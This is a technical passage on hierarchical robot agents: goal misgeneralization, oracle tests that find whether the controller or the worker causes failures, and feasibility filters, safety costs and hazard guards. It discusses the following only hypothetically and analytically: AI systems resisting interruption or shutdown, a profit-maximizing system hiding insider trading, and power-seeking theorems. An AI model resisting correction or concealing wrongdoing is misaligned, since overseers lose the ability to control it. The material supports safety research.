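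Frequent decisions help only if something changes the controller's next choice. A controller that has learned a proxy can choose it again every ten steps, just as the agent in Shah and colleagues' coloured-spheres experiment kept following its misleading partner while losing reward. The 30% in this example has to come from a person who knows what the robot was supposed to do, or from an automatic check that tests for it.

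### Does competence make wrong goals more dangerous?

Langosco et al. and Ngo et al. hold that skill makes a wrong goal more dangerous, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that more capable systems could pursue misaligned goals more effectively. In the simple model, a more skilled worker does more harm when given a wrong goal, but also more good when given a right one. Below the break-even point, the added good outweighs the added harm.

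The danger argument is stronger when a more skilled worker can reach new goals. Suppose a box of irreplaceable records sits on a high shelf, and throwing it away would be worth −4,000. The controller chooses the rubbish 90% of the time, the papers 9.9% and the box 0.1%. The weak worker still reaches goals on the floor 30% of the time but can't reach the shelf, so the value is about 1.5. The strong worker reaches every goal 95% of the time, so the value is about 1.0. The agent does worse with the strong worker, even though only one choice in ten is wrong. An engineer who watched 300 attempts would have a 74% chance of never seeing the controller choose the box.

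The harm from the worst reachable goal depends on the environment. Langosco and colleagues' agents lost only points in video games, and a maze robot has little to damage. Their argument matters most for workers that operate among people or valuable equipment.

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026), Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy prove a more general version of this result for agents that maximize a fixed proxy reward based only on outcomes. They compare two humanoid robots. One runs an untrained network, so it falls over and lies there. The other is superintelligent and maximizes a randomly chosen reward, so it might rearrange the world beyond recognition. Under the conditions of their theorem, simple or random behaviour is safe, and catastrophe requires extraordinary competence. They also find that limiting the agent's capability by the right amount makes outcomes valuable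 as well as safe.

The theorem gives a lower bound on how much a proxy $\hat r$ must reveal about the designers' true preferences $r^*$ if a fully capable agent is to stay above a safety threshold:

$$I(r^*; \hat r) \ge \frac{D}{p_{\text{att}}}.$$

The left side is measured in bits. $D$ compares the threshold with the performance of an agent that optimizes an unrelated goal, and $p_{\text{att}}$ is the greatest chance a capable agent has of bringing about any particular outcome, averaged over possible environments. If the maximum reward is 1, the threshold is 0.5, and the agent with the unrelated goal scores about 0.01, then $D$ is about 2.3 bits. With a $p_{\text{att}}$ of one in a million, the proxy must contain at least 2.3 million bits about the designers' preferences. The designers need that much because most outcomes they could specify as safe will turn out to be unattainable, so they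 have to specify a great many alternatives.

Two assumptions limit how far the theorem applies to a hierarchical agent. The basic version assumes that each outcome's value is independent of the others, so learning that one document is valuable gives no information about the next. Marklund and colleagues relax this by grouping similar outcomes, and argue that the bound would often stay large, but they leave realistic generalization to later work. The theorem also assumes that the agent searches for the outcome with the highest proxy reward. A controller that has only learned to send the robot to the far end of a maze doesn't do this, so the theorem has little bearing on it.

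It is more relevant to a controller that compares many possible goals and picks the one with the highest estimated value, because $q$ then changes with what the worker can do. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* points out that agents that evaluate their targets need to know their own abilities to judge whether a target is feasible. When the worker learns to reach the high shelf, a controller that used to reject the box as out of reach may start to choose it.

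Thorstad argues that capability changes $q$ in the other direction. He expects misgeneralization to become narrower and less likely as systems become more capable and train on a broader range of environments. A simple agent may hoard keys, but any current language model can explain why that is a mistake. When he asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, it refused and gave moral reasons. He adds that no known case of goal misgeneralization comes close to the degree needed for a catastrophe.

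This objection is somewhat persuasive when one broadly trained model serves as both controller and worker. It is much less so when engineers train the worker separately, because the controller learns nothing about which place to choose from the worker's practice at reaching places in a maze. A good answer to a question about keys also doesn't show which goals a model would command in an unfamiliar situation, so researchers need to test its commands directly.

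### What the retargetability theorem proves

The expected loss also depends on which wrong goals a controller is likely to choose. Some researchers expect capable agents to seek power or avoid being switched off, because doing so helps with many goals. In the paper example, a controller that resisted interruption would lower the 30% chance of stopping the robot and so increase the expected loss.

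*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) proves a result that people often cite in support of this expectation. It illustrates the result with the video game Pac-Man. If Pac-Man goes left, a ghost kills him. If he goes right, he can get a cherry or an apple. There are six ways to assign the values 10, 5 and 0 to these three outcomes. Death is best in two of them and a fruit is best in the other four, so a player who always picks the best outcome survives under most of them.

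The general version concerns any procedure that chooses between two sets of outcomes, $A$ and $B$, according to a parameter $\theta$. The parameter might be a list of values, as in Pac-Man. Its *orbit* is the set of versions that we get by rearranging its entries. The procedure is *retargetable* from $A$ to $B$ in $n$ ways if, for every setting that favours $A$, there are $n$ rearrangements that favour $B$, with no rearranged setting counted twice. The theorem then says that in every orbit,

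$$\#\{\theta : B \text{ favoured}\} \;\ge\; n \times \#\{\theta : A \text{ favoured}\}.$$

In Pac-Man, $n$ is 2. The procedure doesn't have to be optimal or even intelligent, so picking an outcome at random qualifies. Always choosing death does not. If $B$ contains the outcomes available only if the agent stays alive, most settings favour staying alive.

Skill matters because an agent can't be redirected to outcomes it can't reach. Turner and Tadepalli discuss *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which the player explores a temple. DQN, an older algorithm, never learned to leave the first room, so no change to the reward could redirect it to another room. Algorithms that explore better are more retargetable. A goal-conditioned worker is retargetable by design, at least for the goals it has learned to reach.

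The theorem is based on a count of possible settings, which doesn't reflect how likely training is to produce each one. Suppose the maze robot can finish in any of six places, a pit that it can't climb out of and five places along the corridor, and the controller sends it to whichever has the highest estimated value. There are 720 ways to order six values, and the pit comes first in 120 of them, so the orders that keep the robot out of the pit outnumber the others by five to one. If the designers always put the target in the pit during training, nearly every trained controller would send the robot there, but the ratio would still be five to one.

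In *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), Thorstad calls this problem *designer neutrality*. We want to know what will happen given the choices designers actually make, but a count over all possible reward functions shows at most that designers should use some judgment. He also cites Dmitri Gallow's result that, if we assume little about the designers, the tendency holds for only a few aims, such as preserving options and leaving less to chance. Thorstad would find money useful but wouldn't rob a bank for it, so a tendency to value something doesn't determine how far an agent will go to get it.

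The experiments on goal misgeneralization weaken one part of his objection by showing that even a correct reward can produce a wrong goal, so good judgment about the reward isn't enough. They support another part because the proxies that appeared, such as the usual corner, the wall beside the coin, and the keys needed to open chests, were closely connected to the intended goal in training and were nothing like random draws from an orbit.

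Turner and Tadepalli say that extending their theorem to trained agents is speculation. They also say that a system is less concerning, though less useful, if people can redirect only its immediate actions and not its final outcomes. A maze worker whose commands last ten steps is closer to this kind of system, since keeping options open for the distant future rarely helps it move six units right. The controller plans for the whole attempt, so it is a more natural place to look for a tendency to keep options open.

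*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) finds an important truth in the idea that power is useful for many goals, but proves that no notion of power based on this idea ranks every pair of options. When two options are unranked, knowing that an agent seeks power doesn't help predict which it will choose. The theorem gives an engineer a reason to test whether a controller avoids interruption, but not a probability that it will.

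### The case for a worker that people can redirect

A skilled worker also makes it more worthwhile to correct the controller. If engineers replace a controller that chooses the wrong goal 30% of the time with one that does so 10% of the time, the value of an attempt rises by 3 with the weak worker and by 9.5 with the strong one. The engineers don't have to retrain the worker, because only its goal input changes, and a worker with no lasting aim of its own has no reason to prefer the old commands.

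John Wentworth's essay *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* proposes something similar for systems without a labelled goal input. Engineers would search a trained network for a general search process and for the network's representation of what the engineers want, then point the process at that representation. This works only if the network has both. A goal-conditioned worker already has a goal input, but someone still has to choose the goal. Wentworth acknowledges that his proposal doesn't solve that problem, and that aiming a superintelligent system at a slightly wrong target would be disastrous.

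In the discussion below the essay, Rohin Shah, lead author of *Goal Misgeneralization*, considered a system in which one part formulates subgoals and passes them to a search routine. He thought most of the difficulty would be in aligning the first part, which in a hierarchical agent is the controller. Wentworth replied that engineers should redirect only the outermost search and let it set its own subproblems. For the maze robot, engineers would change the goal the controller pursues instead of overwriting every command to the worker, because overwriting the commands would mean doing the controller's job themselves.

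They also disagreed about whether skill carries over to a new target. Shah argued that efficient search relies on shortcuts specific to its goal. Another commenter gave the example of Stockfish, a chess program with specialized methods for judging whether a move helps to win. Those methods would be little use if its goal became keeping as many pawns as possible, and it would need new endgame tables. Wentworth replied that many shortcuts depend on the environment rather than the goal. For example, ignoring a maze's walls gives a straight-line estimate of the distance between any two points.

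An engineer can settle this for a goal-conditioned worker by measuring $p$ for the corrected goal. If the worker reaches the old goal 95% of the time and the corrected goal 60% of the time, each right choice in the household example is worth 6 instead of 9.5 until the worker has had more practice. The correction may still be well worth making.

*FAQ*, an essay on *goal agnosticism* by the pseudonymous writer porby, makes a broader safety case. A goal-agnostic system in porby's sense has no unconditional preferences about the outside world, and a random sample of its behaviour has a negligible chance of being a dangerous optimizer. This is different from goal-agnostic competence. The main candidates are models that predict text, which can imitate many characters without permanently adopting the aims of any of them. A goal-agnostic system would have no motive to hide its inner workings from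 researchers.

But porby explicitly excludes an optimizer whose goal people can swap. One example in the essay is a system with a switch that selects between a bot that does nothing and a bot that seeks the worst possible outcomes. The system has no unconditional preferences, but once someone selects the harmful bot, that bot probably won't let them switch back.

The claim that a worker has nothing to defend has a weakness. While a command is active, training favours whatever helps the worker carry it out, which could include preventing an interruption. The maze worker has no chance to learn this, because it has only a few steps per command and can't affect its goal input. A worker that spends hours on one instruction, with people and an off switch within reach, might have that chance. These two limits are therefore a large part of why the maze worker is easy to redirect.

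The essay recommends letting a model infer what the user left unsaid and not running it as a strict optimizer, so that people can respond to mistakes. This doesn't protect against misuse, which porby considers an extreme concern. In the discussion of the *FAQ*, one reader worried that a powerful system without aims might cause irreversible harm by not checking the consequences carefully enough. Another imagined a trading company that tells a system to maximize profit, knowing that it might turn to insider trading. If the system hid this well enough for the company to avoid legal consequences, others would be left to deal with the harm to the market. porby replied that severe failures should be rarer than small ones, and that early, visible failures would push companies to take more care. That is little reassurance about the box on the high shelf, because a controller can make that mistake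 for the first time after hundreds of harmless attempts.

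## Finding out which level caused a failure

When a two-level agent fails, its success rate doesn't show which level to repair. If the controller chose the wrong goals, training the worker more doesn't help, and in the household example it increased the losses. An *oracle test* replaces one level with a perfect or privileged substitute and measures how much of the failure disappears.

### The four runs

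A full test runs the agent in four versions:

1. both levels as trained
2. perfect goals with the learned worker
3. the learned controller with perfect execution
4. perfect goals with perfect execution

All four versions should start from the same situations, with the same scoring method and time limit. The version with two perfect levels checks the test itself. If it scores below the maximum, some task is impossible or the scoring is broken, and neither level caused the failure.

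Perfect goals can come from a simulator with access to the solution, a recording of an expert, or a person who watches the robot and gives it commands. Perfect execution usually requires a simulator, which can produce the result each command specifies. The substitute worker must carry out commands literally, because correcting a bad command would make the controller look better than it is.

### A household robot with two weak levels

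*PAIR* (Pyo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested all four versions in a simulated smart home. The robot's tasks, such as loading a washing machine and starting it, take about ten subtasks each. The controller was Qwen3-VL-8B, a general-purpose vision-language model, and the worker was π0.5. The robot also had *device access*, meaning the controller could operate an appliance by software command instead of having the robot press its buttons. The score is *progress*, the share of the correct plan that the robot completes before its first failed subtask.

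| | Learned worker | Perfect execution |
|---|---|---|
| **Learned controller** | about 9% | 34.1% |
| **Perfect plans** | 24.2% | 100% |

Perfect plans add about 15 points and perfect execution about 25, which together make up 40 points of the roughly 91-point gap. The other 51 points appear only when both levels are perfect, so they can't be assigned to either one.

A simple model shows why the two levels' failures compound. Suppose a task has ten subtasks, and the robot gets each one right with probability $p$. Its average progress is then

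$$\frac{1}{10}\sum_{k=1}^{10} p^k.$$

With perfect plans, average progress was 24.2%, which corresponds to a worker that completes each subtask with probability 0.715. With perfect execution, it was 34.1%, which corresponds to a controller that is right with probability 0.79. If both have to be right and their errors are independent, the probability $p$ of completing each subtask is about 0.565, and average progress falls to 13% even though each level gets most subtasks right.

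The measured figure is a little lower than 13%, perhaps because the two levels also interfered with each other. In the runs without device access, the controller reconsidered its subtask every 5 seconds. More than 80% of the instructions it replaced had lasted only one such interval, while π0.5 running alone took a median of 22 seconds to pick something up. Replacing either level with a perfect one hides this timing mismatch between them, because the controller sees new images only after the subtask has ended when execution is perfect, and an oracle that supplies the plan waits for each subtask to finish.

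### Comparing like with like

All the figures in the table come from the same 40 episodes, one per task, with device access. The baseline is 9.2% in one comparison and 9.6% in the other, which doesn't affect the conclusion. Without device access, perfect plans didn't help π0.5, which made 6.3% progress with them and 6.6% with the learned controller's plans. With device access, the oracle also sent the correct commands to the appliances, and Pyo and colleagues attribute the improvement mainly to those commands. The 15-point gain is therefore little evidence of what a better choice of physical subtasks would achieve.

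Comparing the 6.3% with the 34.1% would overstate the worker's share of the failures, because only the second figure comes from a robot with device access. Changing controllers between runs causes a similar problem. GPT-6 Luna reached 57.3% with perfect execution, the best of the five models tried, but it wasn't the controller in the other runs, so its score doesn't belong in the table.

The fine-tuning set was also small, at 340 demonstrations (5.7 hours), and Pyo and colleagues say this probably contributed to the workers' low scores. Neither π0.5 nor a second worker, GR00T N1.7, finished any of the 120 episodes in the main evaluation. More demonstrations could change which level looks weaker.

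Progress is also an incomplete measure because it stops at the first failure, so skills needed late in a task hardly affect it. With perfect plans and device access, over 90% of the failed attempts got stuck on moving to a place, picking something up or handling a door. To test the later skills, Pyo and colleagues replayed demonstrations up to the moment before a device operation and let the agent take over. Without device access, the agent with π0.5 completed 11.5% of the operations this way, compared with 0.4% in full episodes. With device access, it completed 35.9%, compared with 14.1%.

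### A controller that misled its worker

*Mind the Gap* has the clearest case of a controller at fault. Its agent, Hi-LeWM, pushes a T-shaped block until the scene matches a goal image. When the goal was 50 steps ahead, the agent succeeded 38.7% of the time with its own subgoals, compared with 73.3% when true future states were used as subgoals. The same frozen worker succeeded 52.7% of the time when it pursued the final goal directly, so adding the controller made the agent worse. The 38.7% is the best result from a range of planner settings, so poorly chosen settings are unlikely to explain the gap.

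The controller searches for subgoals using a learned model, which takes the current state and a *macro-action* (a short code for a stretch of movement) and predicts the state that follows. The search tries many sequences of macro-actions, keeps those whose predicted final state is closest to the goal, and samples new ones near them. The worker receives only the first predicted state as its subgoal.

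During training, the model saw only codes made from real movements. The search can pick any code, including ones that correspond to no real movement and for which the model's predictions are meaningless. The damage is visible in the errors of a two-stage prediction, measured against what really happened in the recording:

| Macro-actions | Error at the first stage | Error at the second stage |
|---|---|---|
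| From the recording | 0.081 | 0.216 |
| Chosen by the search | 0.347 | 0.011 |

With real macro-actions, the error grows with distance, as expected. With the codes the search chose, the predicted end state is almost perfect, far better than real movements achieve, but the intermediate state is badly wrong. The search was scored only on the predicted end state, so it found codes for which the model wrongly predicted success. The worker was then given the intermediate state as its goal.

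To keep the search close to real behaviour, the researchers collected macro-action sequences from the training recordings and let the search try only small variations on them. This raised success from 38.7% to 48.7%. Success reached 64.0% when the controller also planned a list of subgoals once at the start and followed it without replanning, which closed almost three quarters of the gap to the success rate with the true subgoals. For goals 75 steps ahead, restricting the search raised success from 15.3% to 32.7%, but with a fixed list it was only 22.0%, probably because a list made so far in advance contains errors that the controller can't correct later.

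*PILOT* (Liu, Cui and Desingh, 2026) shows a similar gap with a different kind of controller, a video model that generates a video of the task being done and uses frames from it as subgoals. Replacing these with frames from an expert's attempt from the same starting position, with everything else unchanged, raised success on the block-pushing task from 80% to 90% for short tasks, from 63% to 93% for medium ones, and from 53% to 83% for long ones. On LIBERO-10, the two-stage tasks in LIBERO, success rose from 60% to 88%.

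The worker may still have had room to improve. It also searches for actions, starting from a trained policy's suggestions. Without those suggestions, success on LIBERO-10 was 22%. Using them improved execution and added 38 points, and better goals would add another 28.

### A worker that can't keep up with good plans

*LADDER* (2026) is the opposite case. It tests robot arms on 145 simulated tasks that require moving between one and ten objects. The best vision-language models split the instruction into exactly the right moves in 93.1% of scenes. Yet an agent with a learned controller finished 25.0% of its attempts, and an agent given the true subgoals finished 29.6%. The second agent was also told when each move was complete, so the 4.6-point difference reflects timing and checking as well as goals. The worker caused nearly all the remaining failures.

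The worker succeeded at 85.4% of single moves. If errors were independent, it would complete five moves in a row 45% of the time. With true subgoals, the agent completed five-move tasks only 11.1% of the time, so independent errors don't fully explain the failures. Videos showed the arm spending most of its time moving aimlessly or trying to reach an object, which is a capability failure in the sense used earlier. Some failures looked more purposeful. In one group of tasks, when π0.5 put an object in the wrong place, it was usually in the wrong container, which fits the earlier evidence that such models don't always follow instructions.

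Replacing the learned worker with hand-built motion routines helped more than perfecting the goals. With these routines and the same vision-language model, the agent completed 40.1% of its attempts. The routines had partly privileged information, because the simulator gave them exact depth measurements, but their execution was still far from perfect.

The controller still had to decide when to go on to the next move. Controllers that didn't check whether a move had worked lost between 33% and 43% of all moves by going on too early. With a visual check, that loss fell to 3.4%. An engineer who tested only the controller's plans would have missed this fault. The high planning score mostly measures how well the controller splits an instruction into steps, because most of the instructions name every object and its destination. That is much easier than choosing a goal when the instruction leaves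 it open.

An engineer who can't test with perfect execution can instead compare two workers of different quality under the same kind of controller. *From Grasps to Dexterity* (Yuan, Liu et al., 2026) makes this comparison with a robot hand that uses tools such as syringes and spray bottles. The controller predicts where the parts of the hand should be at the end of each stage, and the worker moves them there. Training the worker first on 355,000 simulated grasps raised full-task success on the real robot from 14 to 22 out of 54 attempts (25.9% to 40.7%).

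The improvement came from the first two stages. Success at grasping the tool rose from 61% to 78%. Among attempts with a successful grasp, the share that also lined up the tool rose from 70% to 86%. Among attempts that got that far, the share that went on to operate the tool stayed at 61%. More practice at grasping evidently didn't help with the last stage, and we can't tell from this comparison whether the worker's skill or the controller's subgoals held it back.

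### The weaker level can change with the task

One agent can have a weak controller on some tasks and a weak worker on others. In *Latent Goal Prediction from Language for Model-Based Planning*, Barbeau, Roy and colleagues (2026) built an agent called LAGO that turns a written instruction into subgoals and then searches for actions that reach them. For comparison, they gave LAGO subgoals from the true shortest path, recalculated at every step.

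In a simple world of two rooms, LAGO succeeded every time, both with its own subgoals and with the true ones. When a robot arm had to move a cube, LAGO's success fell to 29% and 11% at the two longest distances, and using the true subgoals didn't help. Its own subgoals were good enough, so the failures must have come from execution. Barbeau and colleagues suspect that the agent's model predicts grasping poorly.

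The third setting, Kingdom, is a grid world where the path bends around obstacles and stepping into water ends the attempt. LAGO's own subgoals worked as well as the true ones for routes of 2 and 6 steps, but fell behind from 10 steps onward. Even with true subgoals, success dropped to 76% at 14 steps and 39% at 18. So both the controller and the worker were failing on long routes, and an average over all distances would have hidden how the failures changed with route length.

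Perfect goals also allow a fair comparison of two workers. LAGO's model had learned to predict both subgoals and the effects of actions. Barbeau and colleagues gave the same true subgoals to a version whose model had learned to predict only the effects of actions, and it reached 46% and 15% on the same two long routes. Since the goals were identical, the difference from LAGO's results comes from how well each model predicts the effects of actions.

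### Where the test can mislead

A worker given perfect goals doesn't always achieve its best possible score. In *LADDER*, a second learned worker, Cosmos-3, succeeded 22.2% of the time with true subgoals and 25.6% with a learned controller. The difference is small enough to be chance, but a time limit may also explain it. The true-subgoal version set a move aside if the worker hadn't finished it within a limit chosen for π0.5, which is faster. An expert's route may also not suit the worker, and Liu and colleagues warn that their expert subgoals are "not a strict upper bound".

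A controller may also have adapted to its worker's faults. Suppose the maze worker covers only two thirds of any distance it is told to go. A controller trained alongside it, as in HIRO, could learn to command nine units when it wants six, and the pair would work well. If an engineer replaces the controller with one that gives perfect goals, it commands six units and the robot moves only four. If the engineer instead replaces the worker with one that executes perfectly, the learned controller still commands nine units and the robot overshoots by three. Both replacements make the agent worse, although neither level needs repair. A steady offset between the goals commanded and the positions reached in successful runs suggests that the controller has adapted.

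When the levels are trained separately, the controller can be blamed for the worker's failures. Yuan and colleagues trained their worker only on true subgoals from demonstrations, but in use it receives predicted ones. The worker may handle a slightly wrong prediction badly because it is unfamiliar, even if the goal would have been good enough. Replacing the predictions with true subgoals would remove such failures and make the controller look responsible for all of them.

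True goals differ from a controller's goals in several ways. They serve the task, the worker can usually reach them, they come at the right time, and they resemble the training data. If performance improves when true goals replace the controller's, any of these differences could be the reason. A log of commands and arrivals, as in the maze experiment, helps separate wrong goals from infeasible ones. Hi-LeWM's subgoals were blurred when turned back into pictures and didn't match positions the block could reach. They were bad goals, but there is no sign that the controller was competently pursuing something else.

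### Telling a proxy from a random error

If results improve when the worker is given the true goals, the controller's goals were bad. The controller could be pursuing a proxy or making random mistakes, since true goals would improve results in either case. The two can be told apart by checking, as in the maze experiment, whether the bad goals agree with one another across situations, because random errors would vary.

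Testing whether the controller has a proxy requires scenes with more than one wrong choice. In the ⊃-shaped maze, a robot halfway along the corridor can go only forwards or backwards, so if the target is behind it, every wrong move leads to the far end whether or not the controller has a proxy. A crossing with four corridors works better. Suppose the target was nearly always in the north corridor during training, and the engineer now places it only in the other three. The controller makes 12 wrong choices in 12 different scenes, and 11 of them lead north. If it picked among the three wrong corridors at random, the chance of at least 11 going north would be about 1 in 21,000. This calculation is valid only if the engineer named the north corridor as the suspect before looking at the results.

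The engineer should also compare the controller's error rates when the target is in the north corridor and when it is elsewhere. A controller that heads north by habit makes almost no mistakes in the first case and many in the second, while one that errs at random makes about as many in both. This comparison works even when only one wrong choice is possible, but the scenes have to be equally unfamiliar in other respects, since unfamiliarity can also raise the rate of random errors.

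Consistent errors don't prove that the controller has learned a proxy, because a plain fault can also cause them. If a camera is mounted slightly crooked, every command may miss by the same amount in the same direction. That offset would remain when the target is in the north corridor, whereas errors caused by a proxy would disappear. The engineer can also change the suspected feature. If the north corridor always had a red floor, the engineer can lay the red floor elsewhere and see whether the commands follow it.

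A controller that searches needs one more test, because a single flaw in its model might lead the search to the same bad goal from many starting points, which would look like the effect of a proxy. The engineer can restrict the search to familiar behaviour, as in *Mind the Gap*, and rerun the same scenes. If the bad goals disappear, the search was probably exploiting the model. If the controller still chooses the same wrong destination from ordinary, reachable ones, the fault is more likely in how it scores them.

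## Checking commanded goals and correcting the controller

Once engineers have used tests to trace a failure to the controller's goals, they can check each command before the worker carries it out, or retrain the controller to give better ones. A check is quicker to add and can work without changes to the controller or the worker, but it stops only the kind of bad command it tests for.

### Rejecting goals that the worker can't reach

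Zhao and colleagues built an *evaluator*, a small network that runs alongside an agent and estimates whether the worker can reach a proposed target. It learns by observing the agent, so engineers can add it to an existing system.

The evaluator predicts how many steps the worker will need to get from state $s$ to target $g$. After each recorded step from $s$ to $s'$, it updates its estimate:

$$D(s, g) \leftarrow 1 + D(s', g).$$

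The term on the right counts as 0 if $s'$ matches the target, and as infinite if the attempt ended at $s'$ without reaching it. If the target is two steps from $s'$, it is three steps from $s$. But if the target is a point inside the maze wall, no $s'$ ever matches it, so an estimate that starts at 5 becomes 6, then 7, and keeps growing.

The evaluator learns the probability that the worker will reach the target in each number of steps, using 16 bins. The last bin covers all longer times and the case where the worker never arrives. Adding up the first ten bins gives the probability that the worker arrives within ten steps, so one network covers many deadlines. The agent can then reject a target whose probability is close to zero.

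The choice of training data matters a great deal. Hindsight relabelling with the "future" strategy pairs each step with a state that the agent went on to reach, so an evaluator trained only on such pairs would never see an infeasible target. Zhao and colleagues therefore mix three sources:

- Half of the targets come from the same attempt, including states the agent had already left behind. These teach the evaluator about short distances.
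- A quarter come from other attempts at the same task. In the sword-and-shield game, one attempt may pick up the sword first and another the shield, so a real state from one can be out of reach in the other.
- A quarter come from the agent's own target generator. Only these can include impossible states, such as a picture of the game with no player in it.

The agents trained on 50 layouts of the game and were tested on new ones. About 3% of the generator's proposals were impossible states, and about 5% were real states that the agent could no longer reach. With the evaluator, the agents chose infeasible targets much less often and performed better in the new layouts.

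Small error rates matter most for an agent that plans a chain of subgoals, because one infeasible subgoal ruins the plan. If 8% of proposals are infeasible, a chain of five random proposals contains at least one infeasible subgoal about a third of the time. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* reports that such an agent failed so often on the 12-by-12 game that its results were hard to analyse, so the experiment used an 8-by-8 version. It also reports that a generator trained on "future" states proposed fewer unreachable states, so engineers can also reduce the problem by changing how they train the generator.

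The thesis argues that a better evaluator reduces both capability failures and goal misgeneralization, because an agent that can accurately estimate its own abilities is less likely to favour a problematic target. This is true if goal misgeneralization includes every pursuit of an invalid target, as the thesis uses the term. But it isn't true of goal misgeneralization in Shah and colleagues' sense, because a better evaluator wouldn't help the agent reject a wrong goal that the worker can reach.

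### What a feasibility filter lets through

Suppose a controller gives 100 commands, of which 80 are right, 12 are infeasible and 8 are reachable but wrong. A good filter stops 11 of the infeasible ones. The last column shows the result if the controller keeps replacing each rejected command, with the same error rates as before, until one passes.

| Kind of command | Given | Passed by the filter | After replacement |
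|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 80 | 80 | 89.9 |
| Infeasible | 12 | 1 | 1.1 |
| Reachable but wrong | 8 | 8 | 9.0 |

All 8 wrong goals pass the filter, and replacing the rejected goals adds one more wrong goal on average. The filter is still worth having here because, with the household values of +10 and −40 and a worker that reaches every feasible goal, it raises the total from 480 to about 539. If the controller's reachable goals did more harm than good on average, the filter would increase the harm.

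A filter can also favour the proxy. Zhao and colleagues define feasibility for a particular policy, so the evaluator's estimate depends on what the worker has practised. Suppose the filter rejects any goal the worker has less than a 50% chance of reaching in time. In the altered maze, the right command might be a retreat down the first leg, which the worker has rarely practised and completes 40% of the time, compared with 95% for the usual walk towards the far end. The filter would block the right command and pass the wrong one. A threshold close to zero avoids this, but it lets through more goals the worker will probably miss.

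### Learning which subgoals are unsafe

Another way to check a goal is to consider what would happen if the worker reached it. In *Imagine to Ensure Safety in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, Gorbov, Latyshev and Panov (2026) trained an agent called ITES to avoid unsafe subgoals. In one task, much like the running example, a four-legged robot moves through a C-shaped maze. Each step too close to a wall adds 1 to a penalty total, which should stay within 25 over an attempt of up to 500 steps.

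ITES learns a *cost model*, which estimates the probability that a nearby position is safe. The controller is then trained to favour subgoals that score well on both expected reward and safety. In an early version, this led the controller to choose safe positions that the worker struggled to reach because they were behind obstacles. Gorbov and colleagues therefore added an estimate of the total cost for the rest of the attempt, and a penalty that grows while this estimate is above the limit.

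The route to a safe subgoal can also be unsafe, for example if the robot accelerates too hard. During training, a learned model of the environment predicts where the worker's next actions would lead, and the cost model scores one randomly chosen moment on the predicted route. Scoring every moment worked less well, partly because prediction errors build up over long routes. When Gorbov and colleagues removed this scoring and kept only the safe subgoals, costs varied more.

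| Task | Success | Average cost | Cost limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| C-shaped maze | 88% | 15.2 | 25 |
| W-shaped maze | 35% | 183 | 200 |
| Pushing an object with a robot arm | 42% | 12.8 | 25 |

SafeDreamer, a strong single-level method, never succeeded at any of the three tasks. Its average cost in the C-shaped maze was only 13, but mainly because the robot stayed where it was, so we can conclude little from a low cost without also looking at the success rate.

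ITES met every limit on average, but some of its results in the C-shaped maze must have exceeded the limit of 25. Its cost there was 15.2 ± 17.3. Costs can't be negative, and values between 0 and 25 with that average can't vary so widely.

A safety cost can stop a wrong goal without anyone specifying the right one, but only if the wrong goal causes a kind of harm that the cost measures. The far end of the corridor is as safe as anywhere else in the maze, so the cost model would not rule it out as a destination. In the household example, a cost for collisions would not protect the papers. Someone would have to add the loss of documents to the cost and supply examples of such losses.

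### Guards that reason about hazards

Engineers can't list every dangerous combination of objects and actions in a home. For example, turning on a microwave to heat food is harmless, but it's dangerous if there is a fork inside. *RoboSafe* (2025) describes a guard that uses a vision-language model to judge such cases. The guard needs only the user's instruction, the current scene and the proposed action, not access to the agent's internals.

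Before each action, the guard retrieves the three most relevant examples from a memory of safe and unsafe situations. The model uses these to reason about the scene and write a short test in code, such as one that checks whether the robot is holding a knife. If the test detects a hazard, the guard blocks the action. The guard also derives rules about sequences of actions from the instruction. For example, the robot may have to turn off the stove within two steps of turning it on. If the robot breaks such a rule, the guard inserts the missing action into the plan.

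The researchers tested three simulated household agents, all using GPT-4o as their planner. The table averages results over the agents and includes two other guards. AgentSpec uses rules written by people, and ThinkSafe uses a model to judge whether each action is harmful.

| Guard | Hazardous plans carried out | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.1% | 96.2% |
| AgentSpec | 66.2% | 91.2% |
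| ThinkSafe | 7.6% | 24.1% |
| RoboSafe | 4.8% | 89.0% |

ThinkSafe stopped nearly as many hazards as RoboSafe, but it also prevented most of the useful work. The fixed rules interfered little but missed most hazards. Longer tasks, where the danger came from the order of actions, were harder for every guard. RoboSafe raised the share of these tasks that the agents completed safely from 8% to 32%.

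The hazards in the main test include pouring water on a laptop and putting a fork in a microwave. A model with general knowledge can recognize these without knowing what the user wants. But throwing away a stack of paper looks like an ordinary chore, and it is a serious mistake if the paper isn't rubbish. RoboSafe receives the user's instruction, so a similar guard could compare each command with that instruction. However, the experiments measured protection against hazards, not against harmless-looking mistakes about the goal.

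### What a command reveals about the controller

These checks work best if a command describes what the controller is trying to bring about. HIRO's training doesn't require this. The controller earns the environment's reward for whatever happens after a command, so if commanding an impossible pose makes the robot run faster, the controller can learn to command that pose. HIRO's relabelling of old commands doesn't require it either, since it picks the command that best accounts for the worker's actions.

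*Deep Hierarchical Planning from Pixels* (2022) gives examples of such commands from an agent called Director, whose goals can be displayed as images. To move a simulated humanoid forward, the controller commands a pose with the arms spread wide, and the worker responds by jumping forward energetically. An engineer who took the image literally would think the goal was for the humanoid to stand with open arms. The image may also leave out part of the command, because the underlying code can include speed, which a still picture doesn't show.

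Other commands are easier to read. In Pong, Director's controller commands a higher number on the score display, and the worker achieves it by outplaying the opponent. In a game about collecting objects, the commands show the objects to collect, and the worker reaches them regardless of the wall textures in the image.

A feasibility filter could reject a command with the wrong wall textures, because no state of the game matches the whole image. The command still works, because the worker ignores the part it can't achieve. Zhao and colleagues prove that a target standing for a set of states is infeasible only if every state in the set is infeasible. Engineers could therefore avoid this rejection by letting the command stand for all states in which the agent has reached the object, whatever the walls look like.

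An engineer can interpret less literal commands by recording what the worker does after each one in familiar situations. If the worker always jumps forward when the controller commands "spread arms", then "spread arms" means "jump forward" for this controller and worker. The translation may fail in new situations, where the worker might respond differently, and it needs updating whenever the controller or the worker learns.

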